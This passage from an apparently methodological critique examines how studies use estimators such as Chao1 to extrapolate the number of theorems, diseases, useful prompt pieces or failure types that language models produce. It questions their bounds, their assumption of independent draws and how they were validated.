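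Treating a 100-fold extrapolation as a model's total knowledge changes how the models rank. ChatGPT-3.5 named more different theorems than ChatGPT-4o (868 against 702), but its estimated total is lower (1,064 against 1,189). If these estimates were lower bounds, they couldn't show which model could name more theorems, because ChatGPT-3.5's true total could still be higher than ChatGPT-4o's.

Li and colleagues used cross-validation to choose how many frequency counts to include, and examined how the prompt and the number of queries affected the results. Neither step reveals the true total. The disease totals contradict each other in the same way as the theorem totals. For Mistral-7B, the estimate is 1,723 for diseases affecting particular parts of the body but only 1,276 for all human diseases.

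The assumption of independent draws is also doubtful, because a language model that lists 20 theorems in one answer will probably avoid repeating itself. It would be safer to treat each answer as one sampling unit that can contain several types.

In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) counted short pieces of prompt text that improve a model's performance on a task. If the task is to judge whether writing is concise, one such piece might be "no filler words". They collected candidates from the web, a language model's suggestions and prompts written by an optimisation program. They used the bias-corrected Chao1 formula to estimate how many useful pieces existed.

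Spangher and colleagues treat their estimate of the total number of pieces as a lower bound. They then fit a curve to the performance gained from the pieces found so far, extend it to the estimated total, and call the result an upper bound on what any prompt could achieve. If additional pieces improve performance, a count that is too low makes this upper bound too low as well. They do say that their estimates apply only to what their own search methods could find, and that an undiscovered piece might have an unexpectedly large effect.

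Their validation tested forecasts of performance. The forecasts were off by about 5% midway through the search, and by a negligible amount when predicting the effect of up to eight further pieces. A forecast can be this accurate even if the estimated number of pieces is far too low, as long as the missing pieces are rare or make little difference.

The proposal by Arbuzov and colleagues about the growth of known failure modes concerns failures, but it has no known total number of failure modes for comparison. None of these three studies shows how accurately an estimator counts a language model's failure types. To find out, researchers would need a system with a known set of failures, including some so rare that a typical test campaign would miss them, and a reliable way to decide whether two bad answers are the same type of failure.
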